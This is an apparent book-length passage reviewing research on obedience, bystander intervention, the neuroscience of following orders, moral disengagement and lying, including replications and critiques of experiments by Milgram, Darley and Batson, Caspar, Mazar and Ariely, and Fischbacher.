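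Nobody organised the bystanders, but what they said followed a pattern. They usually began by stating facts or judging Floyd's condition and the officers' conduct, then moved on to questions, then to commands, and only occasionally to insults. Their judgments changed as his condition worsened, from "his nose is bleeding" to "he cannot breathe" and finally "he's dead". Levine and colleagues think the bystanders spoke in this order because members of the public have no right to give orders to the police, so they first tried to establish what everyone could see as grounds for demanding that it stop. They also coordinated their movements without discussion. On four occasions one person stepped off the pavement and others followed.

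The police blocked the bystanders at each point. One officer, Tou Thao, stood between them and Floyd and answered them 49 times, mostly to send them back to the pavement or to dispute what they said. The other three officers answered a total of six times, and five of those answers were about where the bystanders should stand. When a bystander, Donald Williams, stepped into the road, Thao moved towards him and Chauvin drew his pepper spray.

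None of the three mechanisms explains why these people did not pull Chauvin off. They had noticed, they knew it was an emergency, and they took responsibility. One of them, the firefighter Genevieve Hansen, told the officers to check for a pulse. They failed at the last step because Chauvin was armed and had legal authority.

Officer Thomas Lane was one of the police, and five times he raised with his colleagues a concern that a bystander had just voiced. After Hansen's demand about the pulse, Lane asked them, "you got one?" His colleagues ignored him or Chauvin overruled him, and he never pressed the point. Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that the bystanders influenced him. That is plausible, but Lane could also see Floyd for himself, and the timing in a single case can't show which prompted him. His questions resemble those of the Milgram participants who asked whether the learner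 was all right and then left the decision to the experimenter.

### The Good Samaritan study

People can also fail to help when no crowd, danger or authority is present. John Darley and Daniel Batson showed this in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), a study of 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the jobs open to seminary students or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road and a Samaritan stops for him. The experimenter then sent the student to another building to record the talk, telling some that they had a few minutes to spare, some that they should go straight over, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

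Sixty-three per cent of the students with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were on time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Some of those on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan walked past without helping. Philosophers have since used the result to argue about whether compassionate character exists.

The numbers are small, and the 10 per cent is one man out of ten. Of the students whose subject was the parable, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The gap was not statistically significant, and the study is often cited as proof that thinking about the parable made no difference. With 40 people, though, a useful effect might not have reached significance. Hurry had the larger effect, but the data do not rule out that thinking about the parable also helped.

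It is less clear why hurry mattered. Darley and Batson thought some of the late students did not realize the man needed help until they had passed him, which would be a failure at the second of the five steps. Others arrived looking upset, as if they had understood. These students were late for someone who was depending on them, so stopping to help the man meant letting that person down. Darley and Batson thought conflict described them better than callousness. Separating the effect of haste from that of loyalty to the experimenter would require making some students late for something that mattered only to themselves.

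## What happens in the brain when people harm others on orders?

Milgram, Zimbardo and Darley inferred what went on in people's minds from their behaviour and what they said afterwards. Neuroscientists could not simply repeat Milgram's procedure in a scanner, because it deceived and distressed people, and because each participant refused at most once, whereas a brain recording needs many similar decisions to average. In 2016 Emilie Caspar, Julia Christensen, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Haggard published a method that avoids these problems. The shocks are real but mild, and the person giving them and the person receiving them have both agreed to them.

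### Shocks for small payments

*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical version of the experiment. Two volunteers arrive together, and the experimenter raises an electric current to each volunteer's hand until it is mildly painful. One becomes the "agent" and the other the "victim". The agent has one button that shocks the victim and earns the agent five pence, and another that does neither. In some blocks of trials a voice says "You can decide". In others it says "Give a shock" or "Don't give a shock", in random order. The agent can see the victim's hand twitch on live video. Later the two swap roles.

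An agent who has just felt the shock and can see the victim's hand jump has little reason to think it is fake, which was a lasting doubt about Milgram's experiment. But when the choice was theirs, the 25 agents whose scans Caspar and colleagues analysed gave an average of 26 shocks out of a possible 48, and the orders called for 24. Orders therefore made almost no difference to the number of shocks, whereas they greatly raised the voltages in Milgram's experiment, where nearly all participants kept to low ones when they chose for themselves. The method can show how obeying an order differs from acting by choice, but not directly why orders get people to do harm they would otherwise avoid. Some agents may not have thought the shocks wrong, since the victim had agreed to them and would get a turn at giving them.

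### Judging a delay

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action. People tend to flatter themselves when asked about it directly, so Caspar's group measures it indirectly. Each button press triggers a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the person who pressed it estimates the delay. People usually judge such a delay to be shorter when they move voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain's motor area moves their finger. Psychologists call this effect intentional or temporal binding and interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

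*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports that in the 2016 experiment with shocks, the average estimate was 367 milliseconds when agents chose and 426 when they followed orders. The average difference between the two estimates was 0.63 times the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 74 per cent of people would give longer estimates under orders.

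The 2016 design left other explanations open. An agent who had just been the victim might have been retaliating, the free-choice trials always came first, and the experimenter stood next to the agent. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) removed all three problems in a repeat of a 2016 experiment in which agents took money from the victim instead of giving shocks. Forty-five people took part online, and the analysis included 42, the same number as in the original. Participants were always the agent, some began with the ordered trials, and a recording gave the orders. They judged the delay to be 370 milliseconds under orders and 348 by choice. This matched the original result, though the difference was small and the researchers did not check whether participants believed that a real person was losing money.

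It is less clear what the estimates measure. In this replication, orders lengthened them whether or not the participant had just taken any money, so they seem to reflect the loss of a choice, whatever the choice was about. Estimates can also shrink when people only watch an action in a virtual environment, and grow when a task takes more mental effort. Some studies find that the estimates are consistent with people's reports of their own control, and others don't.

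*Only giving orders?* shows that people's time estimates, used to measure their sense of agency, can differ from how responsible they say they feel. Thirty-six women worked in threes, taking turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents judged the delay between action and result to be 437 milliseconds when they chose for themselves and 487 when the commander chose for them. Commanders gave almost identical estimates when they issued the orders (477) and when they only watched (475). Caspar and colleagues concluded that when one person orders another to do something, neither feels agency for the result. Yet the women rated themselves 81.5 per cent responsible when they gave the orders, and 41 per cent when they carried them out. Since the commanders' estimates did not reflect the responsibility they reported, the measure may detect agency only in someone who both chooses an action and performs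 it.

The ratings are also hard to interpret, because a woman who says she was less responsible for a shock she was told to give may be describing the situation accurately.

### Watching the victim's pain

Seeing someone else hurt activates some of the same brain regions as being hurt oneself, chiefly the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Functional MRI detects this activity by tracking changes in blood oxygen. In 2020 Caspar, Kalliopi Ioumpa, Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola reported that regions linked to empathy for pain and regions linked to guilt both responded less when participants watched a shock they had given on orders than one they had chosen to give. The result rests on usable scans from about thirty people, and the weaker response could come from less attention to the screen or less sympathy.

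In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) reanalysed these scans using a pattern of activity across the whole brain that other researchers had derived by showing people pictures of body parts in pain. The pattern still appeared when agents saw the victim get a shock, even when they had acted on orders. Like the virtual reality study of Milgram's procedure, this counts against the idea that obedient people stop noticing the victim.

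The 2021 scanner study found weaker evidence that orders had an effect. The 25 agents inside the scanner underestimated the delay by 73 milliseconds when they chose and by 74 under orders. Another 25 people, who did the task outside the scanner, underestimated it by 192 and 176. That difference was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. Caspar and colleagues suggest that orders have less influence when the experimenter is in another room, as happened when Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone. But the estimates of Akyüz's participants still changed under orders, although the orders were recorded and no experimenter was present.

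Responsibility ratings fell steeply in the scanner. People whose ratings fell most also tended to show the largest change in their estimates (r = .38), but with 25 people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −.02 to .67. Agents whose estimates changed least under orders showed relatively more activity in part of the medial frontal cortex while obeying. Other studies connect this area with choosing actions and holding them back. The researchers think these agents were maintaining their own will. That is possible, but the association came from a search of the whole brain in 25 people and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

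### Commanders, intermediaries and soldiers

Large-scale harm usually passes through a chain of people, many of whom only relay orders. In the 2022 study by Caspar and colleagues, participants acted as commanders, who decided whether an assistant or a robot should shock the victim, or as intermediaries, who passed on the experimenter's decision to the assistant. The study recruited 40 people but could use the scans of only 23, mainly because 12 of the others had given too few shocks. Intermediaries rated themselves 56 per cent responsible and commanders just over 80 per cent, but their brain responses to the victim's pain did not differ reliably. With 23 people, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations.

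Responses in both positions looked weaker than those of the 2020 agents who had freely pressed the button themselves. That fits the idea that distance from the act makes it easier to bear, though the comparison is between different people in different experiments.

A second study used electrodes on the scalp to record the electrical activity of 48 people's brains, a technique called EEG. One brain response to the victim's shock was stronger when a robot had carried out the commander's order than when a person had. Commanders also felt more responsible with the robot (86 per cent) than with the person (76 per cent). People may find it easier to share blame with another person than with a machine, but responsibility ratings in the scanner study were almost the same for both.

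In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested whether living under orders changes how people experience them. Orders lengthened the delay estimates of 39 civilian students but not those of 38 junior officer cadets. In a second experiment, orders lengthened the estimates of 30 senior cadets but not those of 28 junior cadets or 27 privates. The researchers concluded that working in a strict hierarchy may weaken the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training may strengthen it.

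The data do not establish this. The researchers subtracted each person's average from that person's estimates to make people comparable, which removed any difference in overall level. The flat results for junior cadets and privates could therefore mean that they felt little agency throughout, or plenty of it even under orders. The study also compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training. The researchers checked whether cadets with a strong sense of agency were more likely to stay in the army. They found the opposite, so that kind of selection probably doesn't explain the senior cadets' results.

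### Refusing

Almost nobody refuses in these experiments, so they cannot show what is different about people who do. Caspar therefore designed a version in which most of the orders are to give a shock and the experimenter says nothing when an agent presses the other button. *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama, 2022) used this version with 144 students of Rwandan descent, all born after the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The 72 tested in Belgium refused 36.3 per cent of the orders to give a shock, compared with 3.7 per cent for the 72 tested in Rwanda.

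In the EEG recordings, people who refused more often had a stronger response to seeing the victim receive a shock. They also differed in a slow rhythm over the front of the head. They had less of it just after hearing the order, which the researchers took to mean that they paid less attention to the authority. When they did obey, they had more of it just before pressing the button, which the researchers took as a sign of inner conflict.

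The rhythm's apparent link to refusal may only reflect differences between the two countries. Only ten people in Rwanda refused any order to harm, so the researchers analysed both groups together. The Belgian group refused far more often and also differed in the rhythm at both moments, and any such difference between the groups will look related to refusal even if it isn't. The response to the victim's pain is better evidence because it was much the same in both countries. The study provides little evidence about the sense of agency because 78 of the 144 participants could not reliably tell the three delays apart.

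Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says "No!"*, moved the refusal experiment into a hospital scanner in Brussels. Nobody refused an order in their pilot sessions, so the experimenter told participants that they did not have to follow instructions. This version also brought back some deception. The victim was a confederate, and the researchers secretly lowered the current until it made the hand twitch without hurting. Most of the 56 people they analysed refused some orders.

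No brain region was more active when people refused, although the researchers had expected some to be. The angular gyrus and the neighbouring temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain, were more active when people obeyed an order to give a shock. Obeying also meant choosing to hurt someone, so the activity could reflect either obedience or the choice to harm. When the researchers excluded areas that responded to giving shocks in general, only a cluster on the left remained, and they had used a more lenient statistical threshold to find it.

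People's estimates of the delay did not predict how often they refused. If people obey because they lose their sense of agency, the estimates and refusals should have been linked. Another analysis found that people who gave more shocks on orders estimated longer delays (r = .45), but only after adjusting for their other kinds of response.

A year later, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues put 53 Belgian officer cadets through the same procedure and compared them with the 56 civilians (*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, 2025).

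| | Civilians | Officer cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock (first figure: run with delay estimates; second: run with pain ratings) | 75% and 71% | 62% and 66% |
| Refused more than nine tenths of them | 14 people | 6 people |
| Usually gave a shock even when told not to | 5 people | nobody |

The cadets refused somewhat less often, and none of them habitually gave shocks against instructions. Belgian rules barred them from keeping the money, so it went to charity, and a cadet could have thought the shocks were doing some good. The orders came from a researcher, not a superior officer, so the result is weak evidence of what these cadets would do on duty.

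Cadets and civilians used largely the same brain regions, but the regions related to refusing often differed. Among cadets they included the right temporoparietal junction and the insula, and among civilians the left temporoparietal junction and part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that cadets relied more on sharing the victim's feelings and civilians more on working out the victim's point of view. They advise caution about this interpretation, which is warranted because nobody measured the two kinds of empathy separately.

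### Lying and cheating

Brain studies of dishonesty have the advantage that nobody orders the participants to do wrong. In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro and colleagues asked people to advise a partner about how much money was in a jar of pennies, and sometimes gave them a reason to exaggerate. Eighty people took part, 25 of them in a scanner. When exaggerating benefited the adviser, the exaggerations grew over the session, while the response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, shrank. A larger drop in that response predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next decision. People seem to have been getting used to lying, although the amygdala also responds less to many things simply because they have become familiar.

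In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, Sebastian Speer, Ale Smidts and Maarten Boksem (2020) scanned people playing a spot-the-difference game in which they could claim rewards for differences they had not found. More activity in brain regions associated with self-control accompanied honest answers in frequent cheaters, but cheating in people who were usually honest. Sapolsky's popular account of a tired frontal cortex would fit the first group but not the second.

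### From a brain region to a state of mind

Nearly all of these interpretations depend on reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is in a certain mental state. This is risky because most regions are involved in several mental processes. The temporoparietal junction, for example, is active both when people take someone else's perspective and when they redirect their attention. In the Rwandan study, researchers interpreted the slow rhythm as a sign of attention at one moment and of conflict at another, based only on what they expected.

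The whole-brain pain pattern partly solves this problem, because its developers established what it responds to before Caspar and colleagues applied it to obedience. But it was derived from the brain activity of people looking at pictures, and nobody knows how well it measures concern for a person one has just shocked.

Small samples are a further problem. In the 2024 study, the correlation between refusing and activity in one prefrontal region was .65, about three times the size of a typical published effect in social psychology. Tricoche and colleagues corrected their significance tests, but researchers who examine 17 regions at several moments and highlight the largest correlations will still tend to report exaggerated ones.

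Brain recordings have one clear advantage over the explanations people give later. They capture the brain's response to the victim's hand within a second of the shock, before anyone asks participants to explain themselves. In the Rwandan study, feeling responsible was among the best predictors of refusal, but Caspar and colleagues point out that people who had given many shocks may have played down their responsibility afterwards to protect their self-image.

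Such recordings would be most useful if they could predict what a person does next, as the amygdala response did in Garrett's study. In 2024, Tricoche and colleagues tested whether brain activity after one shock predicted refusal of the next order and found no reliable link.

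## How do people do wrong and still think well of themselves?

Most people who pad an expenses claim or let a colleague take the blame have no experimenter telling them to do it, and many of them live with it easily afterwards. Braverman, the social worker who gave the last shock, still thought he was a nice person. The best-known explanation is that people convince themselves that what they did was acceptable.

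### Eight kinds of excuse

People can do wrong and still think well of themselves through what the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argued that people usually keep to their standards because they know they would reproach themselves for breaking them. But self-reproach is not automatic, and people can keep the same standards and find ways not to apply them to what they are doing. Bandura described eight of these ways.

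| Mechanism | What it changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | How the act looks | "I lied about our address to get my son into a decent school." |
| Euphemistic labelling | How the act looks | A manager who sacks forty people calls it "rightsizing". |
| Advantageous comparison | How the act looks | "I round up my expenses, but the directors fly first class." |
| Displacement of responsibility | The person's own part | "Head office told me to sell it to her." |
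| Diffusion of responsibility | The person's own part | "The whole committee voted for it." |
| Ignoring or distorting the consequences | The harm | "The insurance will pay, so nobody loses." |
| Dehumanisation | The victim | A landlord calls his tenants animals and leaves the boiler broken. |
| Attribution of blame | The victim | "She shouldn't have left her phone on the bar." |

People can make a harmful act look better by justifying it morally, describing it in euphemisms or comparing it with something worse. Bandura thought these three methods were the most powerful in combination, because someone who believes he is serving a good cause can be proud of the harm he does.

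Displacement of responsibility is close to Milgram's agentic state, but Bandura, unlike Milgram, distinguished feeling responsible to superiors for doing the job from feeling responsible for its effects. A person can feel the first without the second. Bandura thought such people were the most dangerous subordinates, because people with no sense of duty would stop work when the boss left the room. Many of Milgram's participants did roughly that when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, so they may have handed over responsibility without feeling much duty.

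The most direct experimental support comes from a 1975 study by Bandura and two colleagues. Participants supervised a group of problem solvers and could punish poor work with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Supervisors chose harsher shocks when they had heard the group described as animal-like, and when they set the punishment together rather than alone. Shocks were harshest when both conditions applied. So at least two of the eight mechanisms can change behavior, though the study shows this only in a laboratory where the victims were out of sight.

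Most later research relies on questionnaires. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) asked Italian schoolchildren how far they agreed with excuses such as "small lies do no harm". Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel combined 27 samples of children and adolescents in 2014 and found a correlation of .28 between scores on such questionnaires and aggressive behaviour, a little above average for social psychology. In Funder and Ozer's illustration, 64 of 100 high scorers would be aggressive, compared with 36 of 100 low scorers. Among adults, a synthesis by Luan, Zhao and colleagues covering 20,957 people, *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, linked moral disengagement, among other factors, to wrongdoing on an employer's behalf.

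These correlations don't show that the excuse came first, as Bandura's theory requires. A boy who has been in several fights has a good reason to agree on a questionnaire that fighting is sometimes all right. Often the same person reports both the excuses and the behaviour. High scorers do expect to feel less guilt, which fits the theory, but Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*, treat whether they feel guilty afterwards as a separate question. Bandura's list is a good description of the excuses people make, but it is less certain how often those excuses cause the wrongdoing and how often people only make them afterwards.

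### Cheating a little

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people may not need much of an excuse to cheat a little. In their view, people want both to profit from cheating and to see themselves as honest, and they can do both if they keep the cheating small. Someone who takes a pencil home from the office does not feel like a thief, though he might if he took the price of the pencil from the petty cash.

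In one experiment with 229 students, half first tried to recall ten books they had read at school and half tried to recall the Ten Commandments. They then had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for the two in each that add up to exactly 10. Two students, picked at random, would get $10 for every grid they solved. Some students handed in their work, while others tore out the sheet, kept it and only reported a score.

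Students who handed in their work solved about 3.1 grids, whether they had listed books or the Ten Commandments. Among those who kept their sheets, students who had listed books claimed 4.22, about one grid too many, though they could have claimed all 20. Those who had listed the Commandments claimed 2.77, so a reminder of morality seemed to have stopped the cheating altogether.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories using a plan that the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. Among students who could cheat, those who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids than those who recalled books (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). In the original study, they had claimed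 1.45 fewer. None of the 19 laboratories found a significant reduction, and the result did not depend on how religious the students were.

The students in the replication also hardly cheated. Those who listed books and kept their sheets claimed 0.15 more grids than those who handed them in, compared with 1.16 in the original study. Part of the difference may arise because the original researchers checked the work of the students who handed it in but took the others at their word, which makes an honest miscount look like cheating. Verschuere and colleagues used the students' own counts for both groups. With so little cheating to prevent, the replication cannot show whether a moral reminder would work where cheating is common. But it leaves no good evidence that one does. Verschuere told Medical Xpress (2018) that the theory was "very appealing" but needed more replication.

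In a related 2012 paper, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. Their most striking evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers seemed to admit to driving about 2,400 more miles when they signed first. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that signing first had made no difference in six new studies. The following year the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The recorded mileages, for example, were spread almost evenly from 0 to 50,000 and then stopped, which real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. Other kinds of honesty pledge may still work, but this study is not evidence that they do.

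### Rolling a die in private

A simpler method provides evidence that people limit their cheating. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first number. They paid one Swiss franc for a 1, two for a 2 and so on up to five, but nothing for a 6. They encouraged the students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing did not reveal the first roll. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they knew what a group of honest people would report.

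| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 389 first-time participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| 111 people who took part twice, first time | 11.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 12.6% | 20.7% | 31.5% |
| The same 111, second time | 4.5% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 25.2% | 52.3% |

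Of the 389 people, 35 per cent reported a 5, the best number, though chance should have given it to only 16.7 per cent. If everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, the other 18.3 per cent reported it falsely. Only the 83.3 per cent who rolled something else had any reason to lie, so about 22 per cent of them (18.3/83.3) falsely reported a 5, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 28 per cent.

Only 6.4 per cent of people reported rolling the worst number. If nobody lies to lose money, these people were all honest, and since one honest person in six would roll that number, about six times as many, or 39 per cent, were honest even when lying paid most. This figure is less certain than the other because it depends on about 25 people, and its interval runs from roughly 24 to 53 per cent.

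Others lied but stopped short of the maximum, which is why 27.2 per cent reported a 4. Embarrassment about taking five francs doesn't explain this, because 29 of 34 students took all five when the researchers let them choose a payoff, with no die and so no need to lie. The pattern changed little when the stakes tripled or when another student lost the money. It also persisted when students took their coins from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box anonymously.

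### What the syntheses found

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. Each group's reports were scored so that 0 meant the group earned what honest people would earn and 1 meant that everyone claimed the maximum, as they would if people lied whenever it paid. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes as much as 500-fold hardly changed the average. The Zurich students scored higher than most, at 0.41, with an average payoff of 3.52 francs, against 2.50 for honest reporting and a maximum of 5.

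Several theories could explain this restraint, and Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to choose between them. In one, people drew from an urn, and the researchers raised the chance of drawing the more valuable result from 10 to 60 per cent. The share who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. If people cared only about knowing they were honest, this should have made no difference, because they knew what they had drawn. But other people find a false claim easier to believe when the result is likely. People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could recover the true result. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

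A defender of Mazar's theory could say that people also forgive themselves more easily for a plausible lie. That is hard to rule out, but they would have to fool themselves about something they had seen moments earlier. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, found that about half of participants lied in die experiments and about half in number-puzzle experiments, but those who lied about the puzzles exaggerated much less. In 91 per cent of the puzzle experiments, no one really solved every puzzle, so a perfect score would have been hard to believe. Here too, people may have kept their claims low to be believed rather than to protect their opinion of themselves. The restraint is very well established, but self-image is probably only part of the reason for it.

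Gerlach and colleagues' synthesis, which covers 44,050 choices, is often quoted for how many people lie:

| Task | Share of people who lied |
|---|---|
| Reporting a die roll | 52% |
| Sending advice to another player who stands to lose by it | 51% |
| Reporting how many puzzles they solved | 48% |
| Reporting a coin toss | 30% |

The die figure is an upper limit, because it comes from people who rolled the worst number and so were the most tempted. In *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2023), who run Data Colada, raised the deeper objection that the averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. One coin study offered people in 16 countries a chocolate for the right answer and was counted 48 times, once for every version in every country. Only 18 per cent lied, perhaps because many did not want the chocolate. Gerlach and colleagues corrected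 two errors and made stricter calculations, which gave 50 per cent for dice and 30 for coins. They agreed that the averages describe the experiments done so far. So "half of people lie" fairly summarises certain tasks, but it is a poor estimate of how honest people are in general.

### Failing to notice

Explanations based on moral disengagement and self-image assume that a person sees a moral question. Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel argue in *Blind Spots* (2011) that people often don't. They use the term bounded ethicality for the predictable ways people act against their own values without realising it. A manager who sees a decision as a matter of costs or engineering may never ask whether it is right. Darley and Batson suspected that the late students who walked past the groaning man had similarly failed to see a moral question.

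In an experiment that Tenbrunsel published with David Messick in 1999, people played factory managers who had promised to run expensive pollution controls. They broke the promise more often when they faced weak inspections and small fines than when they faced none. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision and less likely to see it as an ethical one. The fines seem to have led them to treat keeping the promise as a question of cost. This experiment hasn't had a multi-laboratory test comparable to that of the Ten Commandments experiment.

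*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* offers indirect support. In this synthesis, several factors predicted what people did better than what they intended to do. That would be odd if people always deliberated and formed an intention before acting, and the researchers suggested that some unethical choices are closer to impulses. But people may be less candid about their intentions than about their actions. Inattention can also make people honest. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported in the die game, 12 expected the pattern that honest reports would produce, perhaps because it hadn't occurred to them that anyone would lie.

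It is very likely that people sometimes miss the moral side of a decision. We don't know how much wrongdoing this explains, because people caught doing wrong have a reason to claim they didn't notice.

### One step at a time

Bandura thought that people disengage gradually. His example was a prison guard whose only task in 126 executions by gas was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but in the end, he said, "it was just another job."

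The 15-volt steps on Milgram's shock machine seem well suited to helping people do wrong and still think well of themselves. Nobody had to decide to go straight to 450 volts, and a man who had just given a stranger 195 would have found it hard to explain why 210 was wrong. But Milgram never varied the size of the steps, so we can't tell from his results how much they mattered.

Experiments comparing gradual and sudden temptation have had conflicting results. In 2015 David Welsh and colleagues reported that people cheated more when the reward for cheating grew bit by bit than when a large reward came all at once. In 2017 Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to pay a large bribe when the chance came suddenly than when smaller favours led up to it, which may be because a single serious act is easier to justify than a series of small ones.

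Experiments with repeated die rolls also leave open whether small wrongs lead to large ones. Of the 111 people in Zurich who took part twice, 52 per cent reported a 4 or a 5 the first time and 77 per cent the second. They may have been getting used to lying, as the exaggerating advisers in Garrett's brain study seemed to be, or they may have learned that nothing happens to liars. But across the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, people who reported repeatedly claimed less as they went on. So people sometimes get used to doing wrong, but small wrongs do not reliably lead to large ones.

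### Credit for good deeds

Another popular idea, which psychologists call moral licensing, is that people who have done a good deed feel free to do a bad one. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked people to write a story about themselves using either flattering words, such as "caring", or unflattering ones, and then invited them to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, while those who used unflattering ones gave $5.30.

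Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to repeat Sachdeva's results, with samples large enough to detect the effect, and failed each time. Their later synthesis of 91 licensing studies found an average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, but other researchers showed that much of it could come from journals preferring positive results. In a newer synthesis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, the effect was 0.61 standard deviations when someone had watched the good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. People may feel free to behave worse once others have seen them behave well, but there is little support for the claim that a private good deed lets people forgive themselves a bad one.

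### How far to trust the research on cheating

Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, used the pattern of test statistics in 286 results from 99 of the articles in Gerlach and colleagues' synthesis to estimate that 38 per cent of the results would hold up if someone repeated the studies exactly. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, the results were more consistent than honest sampling would normally allow. Bartoš chose and coded every result himself, which might have biased the estimate, but replacing a quarter of them with results from strong hypothetical studies barely changed his conclusions.

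This matters more for findings that a small change, such as a reminder or a signature in a different place, makes people more honest. These are among the least safe claims in the field, since they often enter the literature only because they came out positive. The safest claim is that people lie less than they could. It doesn't depend on a positive result in any one study, because Abeler and colleagues used the reports of all the participants.

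## What do culture, ideology and history add?

Most of the experiments on obedience, helping and cheating took place in the United States or western Europe, so we can learn little from them about how much a society's beliefs and habits contribute to wrongdoing. Milgram originally planned to compare Americans with Germans, whom he expected to be more submissive, using his sessions at Yale as the American half. He never ran the German half, but other researchers repeated his experiment abroad.

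### Obedience in other countries

Thomas Blass, Milgram's biographer, collected these replications. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50* (2011), he reports that about 61 per cent of participants obeyed fully in the American studies and 66 per cent elsewhere, and concludes that a strong readiness to obey authority is universal. An earlier review, Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, lists the separate results and shows how much the procedures differed. It has only eight results from outside the United States, among them these:

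| Country | Obeyed fully | How the study differed from Milgram's |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 87.5% | A student project with 16 participants; the experimenter was 19 |
| Austria | 80% | Supposedly harmful ultrasound instead of shocks |
| Jordan | 73% | The participants were children aged 6 to 16 |
| Spain | 50% | Blass had to work out the rate from a graph |
| Australia | 28% | The orders came from another supposed volunteer |

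These figures don't show whether Australians are less obedient than South Africans, because the American results alone ranged from 31 to 91 per cent, about as widely as the foreign ones. Two American studies found obedience rates of 85 and 91 per cent, so the 85 per cent that David Mantell found in West Germany is weak evidence for Milgram's suspicion about Germans. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* describes a more recent French version in which a game-show host took the experimenter's place and 81 per cent obeyed.

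The evidence supports Blass's claim that destructive obedience is not peculiar to one nation. It does not establish his claim that obedience is equally strong everywhere, because such large differences in procedure could easily hide a real difference between countries. He also found no trend over time in studies published between 1963 and 1985 (the rank correlation between year and obedience was .002), but differences in procedure could hide a trend too.

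### Dice in 23 countries

A better comparison needs one team using the same procedure everywhere. *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) tested whether people lie more in countries where rule-breaking is common. Gächter and Schulz had 2,568 students in 23 countries play the Zurich die-rolling game, with payoffs adjusted for local prices. They measured rule-breaking by combining 2003 figures on corruption, the shadow economy and political rights. These figures predate the experiments by at least eight years, so the students could not have influenced them.

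An honest group would claim 2.5 units of money on average. Students claimed 3.17 in the countries with less rule-breaking and 3.53 in those with more. Gächter and Schulz compared both figures with the 3.47 that people would claim on average if they rolled twice, as instructed, but reported the better roll instead of the first. The average in the countries with more rule-breaking was very close to this. Gächter and Schulz think that people who bend the rule like this can still feel honest, and that they judge how much bending is acceptable by what they see around them.

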